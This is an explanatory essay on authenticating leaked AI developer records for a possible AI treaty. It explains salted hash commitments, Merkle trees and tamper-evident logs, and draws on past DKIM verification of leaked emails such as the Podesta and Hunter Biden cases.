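# Tamper-evident logs and hashes committed in advance as a way to authenticate leaked AI developer records

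## What dispute would a hash committed in advance settle?

Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit or monitor the development of advanced AI. Inspectors under such a treaty would rely partly on records of how a company trained a model, which tests it ran and which computers it used. Some of these records might come from employees rather than from the company. Inspectors could check them using cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of digital files. The company would hand over hashes of its records as it creates them, without showing the records themselves. An inspector who later receives a leaked file could then test whether it matches a hash the inspector already has.

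Suppose an engineer gives inspectors a four-page summary of a training run, the process in which a model learns from data on thousands of specialised chips. The summary lists the dates, the number of chips and a total amount of computation that is twice what the treaty allows. The developer replies that the document is forged and the run never took place. Inspectors can't settle the dispute from the file alone, because a forger can copy the house style, use the right code names and edit the creation date. A forgery this good used to take inside knowledge and days of work. A language model given a few genuine documents can now draft one in minutes, with tables that add up. Easier forgery helps a hostile government that wants to plant a document, and it also helps a guilty developer by making the denial of a real document more believable.

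### The parties and their insiders

Technical papers on treaty verification, such as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), call the two sides the prover and the verifier. The prover is the developer, a company or state laboratory that has to show it kept the rules. The verifier is the inspector, which may be an international body or the rival state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask readers to imagine the governments of the United States and China checking each other, and they assume that attempts to cheat come from well-resourced states. On that assumption, the developer may have an intelligence service supporting its denial, and the inspector may have a motive to accept a forgery or make one, so a method that requires either side to trust the other is of little use.

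Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sketches one possible version of such a bargain. Both countries would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to generate tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence suggested a breach.

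Insiders matter to a treaty like this because much of the activity is hard to see from outside. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. The paper therefore recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, and suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Large projects also employ many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors developers had publicly listed for several well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

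It is less certain how far inspectors could rely on these people. Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more reserved because a state might confine a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and automation may shrink the pool of potential whistleblowers. They also warn that financial rewards could tempt employees to invent allegations, so they suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation.

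The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes individuals with evidence of dangerous AI activity as a key source of information and allows challenge inspections of suspected sites "upon credible information". If a developer can dismiss any leaked file as a forgery, the file may not meet that standard and so never lead to an inspection.

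No treaty of this kind is in force. The American and Chinese presidents ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of that agreement, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains nothing about inspection. A broader agreement looks unlikely for now, judging by the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The dispute over the engineer's summary is therefore hypothetical,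 but developers would have to start handing over fingerprints well before such a dispute arose.

### Hash, salt, commitment, opening and signature

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3, with no visible relation to the first. The same input always gives the same output, so two people who hold identical copies of a file will compute identical hashes without showing each other anything. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash.

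Someone who can guess what a short record says can check the guess against its hash. Suppose a developer's record consists of one line, "Run exceeded the limit: yes". An inspector who knows the format can hash the "yes" and "no" versions and see which matches the committed hash, learning what the record says without receiving it. The developer can prevent this by hashing the record together with a salt, which is a long random value kept secret. With a salt of 256 random bits, the inspector would have to guess the salt as well as the answer, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts.

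A commitment is the value that results, and the developer hands it over now in order to fix the record's content without revealing it. If *m* is the record, *s* the salt and *H* the hash function, the commitment is

*c* = *H*(*s* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means that the developer joins the two end to end. The opening is the pair (*s*, *m*). Anyone who has it can compute the hash again and compare the result with *c*. In the dispute over the training summary, an engineer who leaked the file together with its salt would let the inspector run the check in seconds on an ordinary laptop. With millions of records a developer can commit to the whole collection through a single value and later open one entry without exposing the rest, a technique that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses to check the outputs of AI models.

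*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties cryptographers require of a commitment *c*. It must be hiding, meaning that *c* reveals nothing about the record, and binding, meaning that no one can feasibly open the same *c* to two different records. The paper's example is an insurance company that passes an audit of its AI model and might then quietly use a different model on its customers. A commitment to the audited model, made during the audit, exposes the switch. A commitment to an incriminating training summary would likewise expose a developer that later replaced it with a harmless one.

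The hash function makes the commitment binding. To open *c* to a different record *m*′, the developer needs a salt *s*′ such that *H*(*s*′ ‖ *m*′) equals *H*(*s* ‖ *m*), which would be a collision (two different inputs with the same hash). Finding one in SHA-256 by brute force takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. An outside forger has a harder task, because the forged file has to match a commitment that already exists. That takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts if there is only one commitment to match, and about 2²³⁶ if there are a million, which is still impractical.

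A hash alone, however, doesn't show who committed to it. Anyone can compute the hash of anything, so a developer could claim that the inspector had made up the commitment. A digital signature ties the commitment to the developer. The developer uses a secret key to compute a value from a message, such as "commitment 2cf24dba…, delivered 3 March", and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly those words. If someone alters the message to read "4 March", the check fails. The inspector can sign a receipt in the same way, so that neither side can later dispute what the developer delivered.

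### Why the date matters

A signature alone does not prove when it was made, because whoever holds the secret key can sign a document today and put last year's date on it. The evidence of timing has to come from the handover, which shows that the inspector already held the commitment on a known day.

Suppose the developer delivers its commitments on 3 March and the engineer leaks the summary in September. If the summary matches a commitment, its text was complete by 3 March. A forger who wanted to frame the developer would have had to predict, months before the leak, which document would be damaging, and plant it among the developer's records before the developer hashed them. If the developer instead delivers its first hashes in October, after the leak, it can write a clean version of the summary, hash that, and present it as the original. The October hash would be as mathematically sound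 as the March one, but it would not help settle whether the leaked summary is genuine.

The same problem arises in other fields. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a way to keep evidence of what AI agents do inside companies, credits the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta with practical methods of time-stamping digital documents that make them difficult to backdate or forward-date. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) deals with a company that hides a mark in its model so that it can later recognise a stolen copy. The paper advises the company to publish a commitment to the secret key, the detection method and the threshold for a positive result before it releases the model, and to fix the test before it looks at any suspect model, so that it can't adjust the test to get a positive result.

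The commitment date shows only the latest time the file could have been created. A file committed on 3 March might be a day old or three years old. An early date doesn't guarantee good faith either, because a developer that plans a violation from the outset has a reason to falsify its records from the outset and can commit to them on schedule. An early commitment only prevents either side from tailoring its account to a particular leak after the leak has happened.

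### Existence, integrity and truth

People arguing about a leaked file often confuse three separate questions. The first is existence, or whether the developer had the file. The second is integrity, or whether the inspector's copy matches the developer's character for character. The third is truth, or whether the events the file describes happened.

A commitment answers the first two. If the salted hash of the engineer's summary matches a value the developer signed in March, the developer had that exact text in its records then, and nobody has changed a figure in it since. This rebuts both the claim that the document was fabricated and the subtler claim that it is real but someone altered the key number.

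The match does not answer the third question. The summary might be a planning document for a run that managers cancelled, or a draft with a misplaced decimal point. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* calls the evidentiary claim "intentionally limited" for a similar reason. A hash lodged in advance can help prove that a record existed at that time and has not changed since, but identity, authorisation and accountability need separate controls. In the leak case, a match would not show who wrote the summary or whether anyone senior approved it. To learn whether the run took place, inspectors would still have to interview staff, examine chip-use records or re-run part of the declared work.

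This limited answer is still useful, because a developer that can no longer call the summary a forgery has to explain it. Inspectors can test an explanation such as "we cancelled that run" against power use and staff testimony. A match could also supply the credible information that the draft treaty requires before a challenge inspection, and the independent confirmation that Baker and colleagues would require for rewards. Both uses are inferences from those texts, which do not propose committed hashes for either purpose.

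### Where the parts of the idea come from

Each part of this approach has already been published. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four ways to verify what developers do, including whistleblower protections and audit trails that are difficult to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography. It does not use the audit trails to check whistleblowers' evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on a data centre's cables that hash all the traffic, so that an auditor can later demand the original data for checking. Before this work on AI, nuclear arms-control researchers worked on commitments to weapons declarations. The signatures that mail servers attach to messages have also helped outsiders check leaked email.

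A footnote in Baker and colleagues comes closest to the full idea. They imagine a personal computer, watched by both sides, on which the developer places claims such as its training code and how it divided its computing power among projects. Employees privately read the claims about their own work and can tell the inspector if something is wrong. The inspector may also take away a hash to check that the claims match those the developer has made elsewhere.

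That hash is used to compare one statement by the developer with another. Authenticating a leak would instead mean comparing a file that the developer disowns with a hash that the inspector already holds. The mathematics would change little, but no published design appears to make this change and specify which records a developer must commit to, how often, and what happens when an insider brings a file that matches no committed hash.

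## Has a cryptographic record ever shown that a leak was real?

Yes, cryptographic records have shown that leaked emails were real. Since 2016, journalists have checked leaked messages against digital signatures that mail servers attached when sending them, sometimes years before the leak. Engineers built the signature system, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), to stop spam, not to create evidence. But it provides what the engineer's training summary would need, a value that authenticates the document and existed before anyone disputed it.

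### A spam defence that outlived its purpose

Early email did not verify senders, so spammers posed as banks, bosses and friends. DKIM, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in 2007, lets a receiving server check that a message came from its stated domain. The sending server signs every outgoing message, and the receiving server checks the signature on arrival and uses the result to filter spam. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in a 2020 post on his blog Cryptography Engineering that this guarantee only needs to hold for hours, or at most days.

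The signatures last much longer than that, because they stay in the mailbox with the messages. At first this hardly mattered, since many of them were weak. In 2012 the security researcher Zachary Harris showed that Google and several other companies were signing with 512-bit keys. He could crack such a key within hours on rented computers, and he forged emails from Google's founders this way. Google and other providers moved to keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits, which stopped the forgeries and also made each signature a lasting proof of origin. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2021) reports that Jon Callas, one of DKIM's authors, has called this lasting proof an unintended design flaw, and it proposes a way to remove it.

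### How to check an old message

The operator of a mail server publishes the server's public key in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names. When a user sends a message, the server hashes the body and uses its secret key to sign that hash along with headers such as the sender, recipient, subject and date. It then adds a line to the message containing the signature and the public key's location in the DNS. The receiving server fetches the key and uses it to check the message against the signature.

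Anyone who wants to authenticate a leak years later repeats that last step. They need the raw message with its full headers, because a printout or screenshot doesn't preserve the exact characters the server signed. *DKIM*, by the programmer Ian Jackson, writing as diziet (2023), explains the software's possible results for ordinary users. "Pass" means the signed text has not changed. "Body has been altered" often means only that somebody saved the file badly. If an old message returns "bad RSA signature" or "public key: not available", the provider has probably replaced its key, and the checker can't learn from the result whether the message is genuine.

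An industry group recommends that operators replace their keys every six months. The check can still work after a key is replaced if someone kept a copy of the old public key. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016, and because people had archived it, a researcher could verify a 2015 message in 2020. Anyone who checks a message this way has to trust the archive, although several independent copies make an error unlikely.

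### The first cases

In March 2016 hackers broke into the Gmail account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and WikiLeaks published his emails that autumn. Readers had reason to doubt messages supplied by thieves, so WikiLeaks displayed the DKIM result for each one, and anyone could repeat the check. An earlier version of *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019) noted that the signatures on leaked Democratic emails sometimes directly contradicted disavowals by party officials. This is the closest episode to the dispute over the training summary, because people with a motive to disown documents did so, and a value computed before the leak showed that they were wrong.

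In 2017 the investigative newsroom ProPublica used DKIM to check abusive emails that President Trump's personal lawyer, Marc Kasowitz, had apparently sent to a critic. The critic handed over the emails himself, which makes this case more like an insider's disclosure than a hack. In 2018 the Associated Press checked leaked emails about a Russian lawyer who had met Donald Trump Jr., reported that they tied her to Russian officials, and released its verification software.

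The 2015 email whose verification depended on Google's archived key came from a laptop said to belong to Hunter Biden. In it, an adviser to Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, discussed an introduction to Hunter's father, Joe Biden. The security expert Robert Graham tested the email for the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, in October 2020, when Joe Biden was running for president. He found that the sender, recipient, subject, date and body had not changed since Google's server signed them. He said a forger would have had to break into Google and steal the secret key.

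### Two experts and one contaminated drive

A much larger test came in 2022. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* recounts that The Washington Post asked two experts to examine a portable drive it had obtained from a conservative political researcher. The drive purportedly held the laptop's data. The experts were Jake Williams, a computer forensics specialist, and Green, who had argued sixteen months earlier that nobody should be able to verify old email in this way.

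The drive held 286,000 user files, and the Post counted nearly 129,000 emails on it. Green, working with two graduate students, verified 1,828 of the emails. Williams verified nearly 22,000, including almost all of Green's, but this was still only about 17% of the emails and less than 8% of the files. The laptop's mail program had slightly altered many messages with attachments as it downloaded them, so their signatures no longer matched. Williams verified more because he used software to reverse these changes, not because the experts disagreed about which messages were authentic. A system for matching leaked files to committed hashes would also have to deal with files that had been slightly altered.

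Most of the remaining material had no signature to test. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Into Hunter Biden’s Laptop Found Problems With Determining Authenticity* describes damaged internal data and signs of interference by people other than Biden. Longer extracts from the Post's report appear in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022), a post hostile to the Republicans promoting the laptop. Other people had written files to the drive before and after the first news stories, and repeated copying had deleted logs that forensic examiners use to authenticate files. Williams found no evidence of tampering, but some of the records that would have revealed it were missing. The best-known email, which seemed to promise "the big guy" a share of a business deal, had no verifiable signature, so the experts could neither confirm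 nor disprove it.

The 22,000 verified emails had been handled just as carelessly, but their signatures were still valid because a signature depends only on the characters of the message, not on who has held the file. The Post could therefore publish a separate story drawing on verified emails about Hunter Biden's dealings with a Chinese energy company, which had paid him nearly $5 million. A leaked training summary might also pass through several people before it reached an inspector, and a committed hash would work equally well in that case.

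Both experts were more cautious about the verified emails from Burisma, which they thought were probably authentic. They warned that hackers who had broken into the company could have produced valid signatures, which was much less likely with Google. A security firm had said that hackers did break into Burisma. Signatures from a large outside provider are persuasive partly because the provider has no stake in the dispute and guards its systems well. An AI developer that runs its own mail server signs its own mail, so it could dispute an embarrassing email by saying that someone had stolen the signing key.

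CBS News had a forensic firm examine a different copy of the laptop's data, with more than 120,000 emails, and the firm had no doubt that Hunter Biden had created the data. This copy lacked the later additions found in some others. His lawyer replied that people had repeatedly tried to hack and distort his client's data, but did not address the files the firm had examined. Such a general denial is much weaker against a signed email than against the roughly 264,000 files on the Post's drive that nobody could verify.

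### What a valid signature left open

Graham pointed out the limits of his own check, and *What 'DKIM' Verification Of Hunter Biden Email Proves* (Ford, 2020) explained them to readers who had seen the message described as "unquestionably authentic". Like a matching hash, the signature did not show that the email's statements were true. The introduction mentioned in the email could have been a secret meeting or a handshake at a Washington reception. The signature also did not show who controlled the two accounts in 2015. Someone could in theory have posed as the Burisma adviser, but Graham thought this unlikely because the impostor would have had to plant a dull message years before it became useful.

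DKIM cannot identify who sent a message because the server signs for anyone who has logged in. A server administrator commented on Green's post that he could send a validly signed message from any address his machine hosted. For a leak from an AI company, a valid signature would therefore show that a message left the company's server, but the company might still say that an intruder or a disgruntled colleague had written it.

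Each signature also covers only one message, so a leaker can release a damaging email and withhold the reply that explains it, and every released message will still pass. When Bloomberg News (2025) vetted thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein using cryptographic analysis, metadata and outside sources, it found no meaningful evidence of fakery but did find evidence that some emails had been deleted. A leaker can also add forgeries to a genuine collection, as hackers allegedly did in an episode that the 2019 version of *KeyForge* mentions. Readers who hear that thousands of messages have passed may then also trust the ones nobody could test.

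Attachments to a verified email still need careful checking. An attachment is part of the message body, so the DKIM signature normally covers it. Although DKIM lets a server leave part of a message unsigned, this is rare. A copy saved as a separate file has no signature, and neither does a document that the email only links to. An attachment that passes the check may still be a forgery that the sender forwarded in good faith. Bloomberg examined the attachments to Epstein's emails separately, and it strongly authenticated only a portion of the emails themselves.

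Jackson mentions in passing that mail systems often don't apply DKIM to messages between two users of the same system. This may be the largest gap for an AI developer's records, since emails between its engineers might be unsigned even though their emails to outside suppliers would be signed. DKIM also doesn't sign training logs, chat messages or shared documents. An inspector could not rely on it for the four-page summary unless somebody had emailed the file to an outside address.

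### Publishing the keys so that anyone can forge

In his 2020 post, Green asked Google to end this kind of verification by replacing its signing keys every few weeks and publishing the secret half of each retired pair. Anyone could then write a message dated 2015 and give it a valid signature from that period, so a signature would prove nothing about a leaked email. New mail would keep its protection against spam, because the current secret key would stay secret.

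Replacing the keys without publishing the old secret ones would not be enough, because news organisations can archive the public keys. Green also argued that capable attackers may already have stolen some of Google's old secret keys, since they are not among the company's best-guarded assets. If so, those attackers can already forge old emails that everyone else would accept as genuine.

Critics pointed out that a thief can still prove a message is genuine by showing it to others before the provider publishes the key. The thief could also register the hash of each stolen email with a public time-stamping service on the day it arrived, and later show that the signed message existed before anyone could have forged it. Green agreed but considered this threat rare. He was worried about a thief who breaks into an account today and finds ten years of signed mail.

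Under a treaty, the exception would become normal. If an inspector already holds a dated hash of a signed email, the company cannot make that email deniable by later publishing its signing key.

### KeyForge and its costs

Replacing keys frequently is awkward because administrators often change DNS entries by hand, mistakes can stop an organisation's mail, and other servers may keep using an outdated copy of an entry. *KeyForge* avoids this by keeping one public key in place for about two years and deriving many short-lived secret keys from a single master key. These secret keys form a tree with branches for years, months and days, and each day is divided into 96 periods of 15 minutes. The server signs a message with the key for a period about 15 minutes ahead, to leave time for delivery. It publishes that key five minutes after the period ends, in case clocks disagree, and anyone can then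 forge messages for that period.

A key higher in the tree generates all the keys below it. Once a day is over, the server can publish one key for the whole day instead of 96, and later one key for the month. Publishing a separate key for each of the roughly 70,000 periods in two years would take around 4.5 megabytes, while a tree with four evenly sized levels needs about 4 kilobytes.

Specter and colleagues chose the 15-minute limit by measuring delivery times in the leaked Podesta emails. Of 48,246 messages with usable timestamps, 47,349 (about 98%) arrived in less than 12 minutes. They built two versions of KeyForge and compared them with RSA-2048, the signature scheme DKIM commonly uses. KeyForgeB uses newer mathematics that produces short signatures, and KeyForgeC links ordinary signatures in a chain. They measured speed on one core of a 2017 laptop.

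| Scheme | Signature size | Signing operations per second | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 256 bytes | 1,075 | 19,966 |
| KeyForgeB | 98 bytes | 2,932 | 298 |
| KeyForgeC | 160 bytes | 17,197 | 7,541 |

Specter and colleagues report a 42% bandwidth saving in their abstract, but the sizes in the table imply 62% for KeyForgeB and 38% for KeyForgeC. Both versions sign faster than RSA but check signatures more slowly. The slower check would probably matter little, because reading and hashing an average message from the Podesta collection took about 10 milliseconds, three times as long as even KeyForgeB's check. A second design, TimeForge, makes signatures forgeable over time even if the server never publishes anything, but its signatures are 841 bytes long and it can check only about 43 a second.

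KeyForge protects a mailbox that someone copies after the fact, but a thief who watches the account live can still show each message to others within the 15 minutes. To counter this, an extended version, KeyForge+, lets any user request forged messages addressed to themselves, so access to an account no longer proves what its owner received. KeyForge+ requires extra exchanges between servers, and the paper describes the basic version as more realistic to deploy.

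### Privacy, wrongdoing and the providers

The privacy case for deniable email is that users never asked for their messages to be provably real. Someone who writes to a friend or a doctor does not expect their mail provider to give a thief proof that the message is genuine. Such proof makes stolen mail more useful for blackmail and easier to sell, and most victims are not politicians. A breach at Yahoo in 2013 compromised all three billion of its accounts. Specter and colleagues add that deniable email would still let people deliberately sign a contract and let reporters confirm a document through interviews and cross-checking. It would remove only the automatic proof that can instantly authenticate millions of messages.

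Several readers of Green's post were unconvinced. One wrote that deniability would provide "a hiding place for scoundrels" and that lasting signatures also protect innocent people from blackmail with convincing forgeries. The same reader saw no evidence that DKIM had led to more theft. Another feared that the public would go on believing signed messages after the keys were published. Callas had called the lasting proof a "flaw", but a commenter who claimed to be one of DKIM's authors called it "a nice accident" that helps companies investigate employee misconduct.

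The critics have a point about theft. The privacy argument rests on a plausible incentive that nobody seems to have measured, and *KeyForge* concedes that the 2016 theft from the Democratic National Committee might have happened without DKIM. The objection that users never consented is stronger, but it matters less for a treaty log, which a developer would join knowingly. It would still apply to employees whose messages the developer committed without asking them.

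No large provider appears to have adopted either proposal, although Specter and colleagues consulted Gmail's security team about their design. In 2023 Jackson released dkim-rotate, a free tool that automatically replaces and publishes keys, after running an earlier version on his own server for a year without trouble. His rough guess was that most people's providers were doing nothing of the kind. When a reader brought up Fastmail, a mid-sized provider, Jackson found that it revoked old keys after perhaps two or three weeks but saw no sign that it published the secret keys. Bloomberg's 2025 result also suggests that the providers concerned had not already released their secret signing keys, because its cryptographic checks could not otherwise have strongly authenticated any of Epstein's emails.

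## How does a log reveal that someone has changed it?

A log reveals changes because its latest hash depends on every record entered so far. If an outsider holds a copy of an earlier hash, the log's owner can't alter, remove or insert records before that point without causing a mismatch with the copy. DKIM signatures lack this property because each covers only one email.

### Linked timestamps

The idea of a log that reveals changes began with disputes over who had invented something first. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the laboratory notebook. A scientist fills its numbered, sewn-in pages in order and leaves none blank, so a later insertion is visible. A digital file lacks these safeguards, so someone can change it without leaving a trace on the disk.

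The simplest substitute would be a company that keeps a dated copy of every document, but it could read its clients' secrets and might lose the copies. If clients send only a hash, the company can sign it together with the date and return it, without seeing any secrets or storing anything. It could still help a dishonest client by signing a false date.

Haber and Stornetta's answer was to link the certificates. For request number *n* the company signs

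(*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ),

where *t*ₙ is the time, *id*ₙ the client and *y*ₙ the hash of the client's document. The last item ties the certificate to the one before:

*L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*L*ₙ₋₁)).

The company also tells each client who made the next request. If someone asks it in September to backdate a document to March, the false date can be detected because other clients already hold the certificates that followed in March, and none of them contains the new document's hash. Dating a document in the future fails too, because the certificate would have to include hashes that clients have not yet submitted. A sceptic can contact the next client in the sequence, check that client's certificate, and continue along the sequence until satisfied.

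Haber and Stornetta found one remaining way to cheat: preparing a fake chain of timestamps long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. This is difficult when the entries come from many unrelated clients, but an AI developer whose log held only its own records could do it easily, because no outsider would have any of the timestamp certificates.

### The hash chain

Without the clients and the clock, what remains is a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give its formula as

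*C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ),

where *X*ᵢ is the new entry and *C*ᵢ the value of the chain after adding it. If a developer edits entry 3, *C*₃ changes. So does *C*₄, which includes *C*₃, and so does every value after that. An inspector who holds *C*₁₀₀₀ therefore has 32 bytes that fix the content and order of a thousand entries. Checking one old entry against that value is laborious, however, because the inspector must also receive every entry that came after it, or at least its hash.

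### Protecting old entries from an intruder

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, asked what happens to a log when an attacker takes over the machine that writes it. Their examples include an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts a trusted computer at a bank. Each log entry carries the current value of a hash chain and a keyed checksum of that value, which nobody can compute without the secret key *A*ⱼ. As soon as the machine has written the entry, it replaces the key with the key's own hash,

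*A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ),

and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds *A*₅₀₁ and can compute all later keys, but can't run the hash backwards to get *A*₅₀₀. The intruder can delete earlier entries but not replace them, and the trusted computer will notice the gap at the next contact. Nothing protects entries written after the break-in, since the attacker then controls what the machine records.

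This would help an honest developer show that a hacker had not rewritten its history, but a dishonest developer could keep a copy of the first key, derive all the others and rewrite everything. The trusted computer also has the first key, so an inspector running it could fabricate entries too, unless the developer also signs them. To guard against the developer, a treaty would need Crosby and Wallach's harsher assumption that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the first day.

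Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that machines record each other's chain values in their own logs. Anyone who rewrites one log must then rewrite the others to hide the change. For AI records, this would be most useful when the machines have different owners, such as a developer and the cloud company that rents it chips.

### Eight records under one root

Like a chain, a Merkle tree fixes a whole collection of records, but it makes checking one of them much quicker. Suppose the developer logs eight records on 3 March and the sixth is the engineer's training summary. The developer salts and hashes each record to get the commitments *c*₁ to *c*₈. It then hashes each commitment again and keeps combining the results in pairs until one value is left.

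| Level | Hashes | Changes if record 6 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | h₁ = H(0 ‖ c₁), and likewise h₂ to h₈ | h₆ |
| Pairs | h₁₂ = H(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆, h₇₈ | h₅₆ |
| Fours | h₁₂₃₄ = H(1 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈ = H(1 ‖ h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈) | h₅₆₇₈ |
| Root | R = H(1 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈) | R |

The 0 marks a record and the 1 marks a combination, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The developer signs R and gives it to the inspector.

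In September the engineer leaks the summary and its salt. An inclusion proof for it consists of three hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The inspector works upwards:

1. Hash the salt and the file to get c₆, then compute h₆ = H(0 ‖ c₆).
2. Combine with h₅ to get h₅₆ = H(1 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆).
3. Combine with h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈ = H(1 ‖ h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈).
4. Combine with h₁₂₃₄ to get H(1 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈), and compare the result with R.

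If the two values are equal, the leaked file is the sixth record that the developer committed to in March. Anyone can supply the proof, and it needs no signature, because false hashes would not produce R. It also reveals nothing about the content of the other seven records.

Suppose the developer edits the summary so that the total computation falls below the treaty limit, and presents the edited file as the original. The inspector gets a different c₆, which changes h₆, h₅₆ and h₅₆₇₈, so the resulting root does not match R. The developer might try to supply a false h₅ that makes step 2 still give the old h₅₆, but this would require finding a second input for an existing hash, which is as impractical as forging a file to fit a commitment.

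### A million records, and a log that keeps growing

Each time the number of records doubles, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach tested their version, the history tree, on a log of 80 million events. Its proofs were about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or around 800 megabytes. One processor core added 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

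The history tree was designed for a log that never stops growing. An inspector who receives a new root every day has to know that the new tree still contains the old one, and a consistency proof shows this. Suppose the developer had signed an earlier root when the log held only six records:

R₆ = H(1 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆).

After two more records the root is R. To connect R to R₆, the developer supplies h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The inspector combines the first two hashes and should get R₆, then combines all three and should get R. Since both roots come from the same h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆, the first six records have not changed. If the developer had altered record 3 in between, h₁₂₃₄ would be different in the new tree, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

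Crosby and Wallach point out that an auditor can discard the old root after this check. A treaty inspector should keep it, because its dated receipt is the evidence of when the records existed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021), a technical specification for public logs, sets out both kinds of proof.

The history tree can also carry labels. In Crosby and Wallach's banking example, each hash in the tree is labeled with the value of the largest transaction beneath it, so an auditor can request every transaction above a certain value and verify that the list is complete. A developer could similarly label training runs with their total computation, although whoever writes the label could understate it. With labels, the developer and auditor can also agree on which old records the developer may delete, and the developer can prove that it deleted nothing else.

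### Why the roots have to leave the building

None of this stops a developer that keeps both the log and its roots to itself. It can change record 6, recompute the tree and sign the new root with an old date. Every inclusion and consistency proof will then work on the false version. Recomputing the tree takes little time. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 AI audit records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple processor, which suggests that a million records would take about a second.

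The remedy is to put each root where the developer can't take it back. The company Surety has run a hash chain based on Haber and Stornetta's work since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the chain's then-current value printed in the New York Times. To backdate an entry, Surety would have to replace old newspapers in libraries and homes. Under a treaty, the developer could send each root directly to the inspector and get a signed receipt. A root with a typical 64-byte signature takes up 96 bytes, so a year of daily roots would fit in about 35 kilobytes.

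The developer has to deliver roots on a schedule fixed in advance. Otherwise, it might withhold them after an incident while it decided what the records should contain. With a daily deadline, the inspector notices a missing root the same day. The developer can still edit any record entered since the last root without being detected. Hourly roots would limit that window to an hour and still take up less than a megabyte a year. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes something similar for fleets of robots, with the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator all holding the root for each fixed period.

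### Two versions of the same log

A developer could deliver every root on time and still cheat by keeping two logs, a fraud called a split view. The internal log contains the real training summary, and employees can obtain inclusion proofs from it. The other contains a harmless summary, and the developer sends its roots to the inspector. Each log grows correctly and passes every test on its own. The engineer's leaked file would not match the inspector's root, even though she had seen it logged.

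An inspector can detect a second log by comparing roots. If the developer has signed two different roots for logs of the same length, the two signatures prove misconduct. If the lengths differ, the inspector can demand a consistency proof, which the developer cannot produce. Crosby and Wallach therefore want everyone who receives a root to pass it on immediately to independent auditors, a practice engineers call gossip. In the treaty case, an employee with a copy of a single signed internal root could reveal the second log.

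Signed roots do sometimes contradict each other by accident. The certificate company Venafi signed conflicting roots for its public log after a storage outage, as its staff and outside engineers discussed in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017). (An STH, or signed tree head, is a signed root together with the length of the log.)

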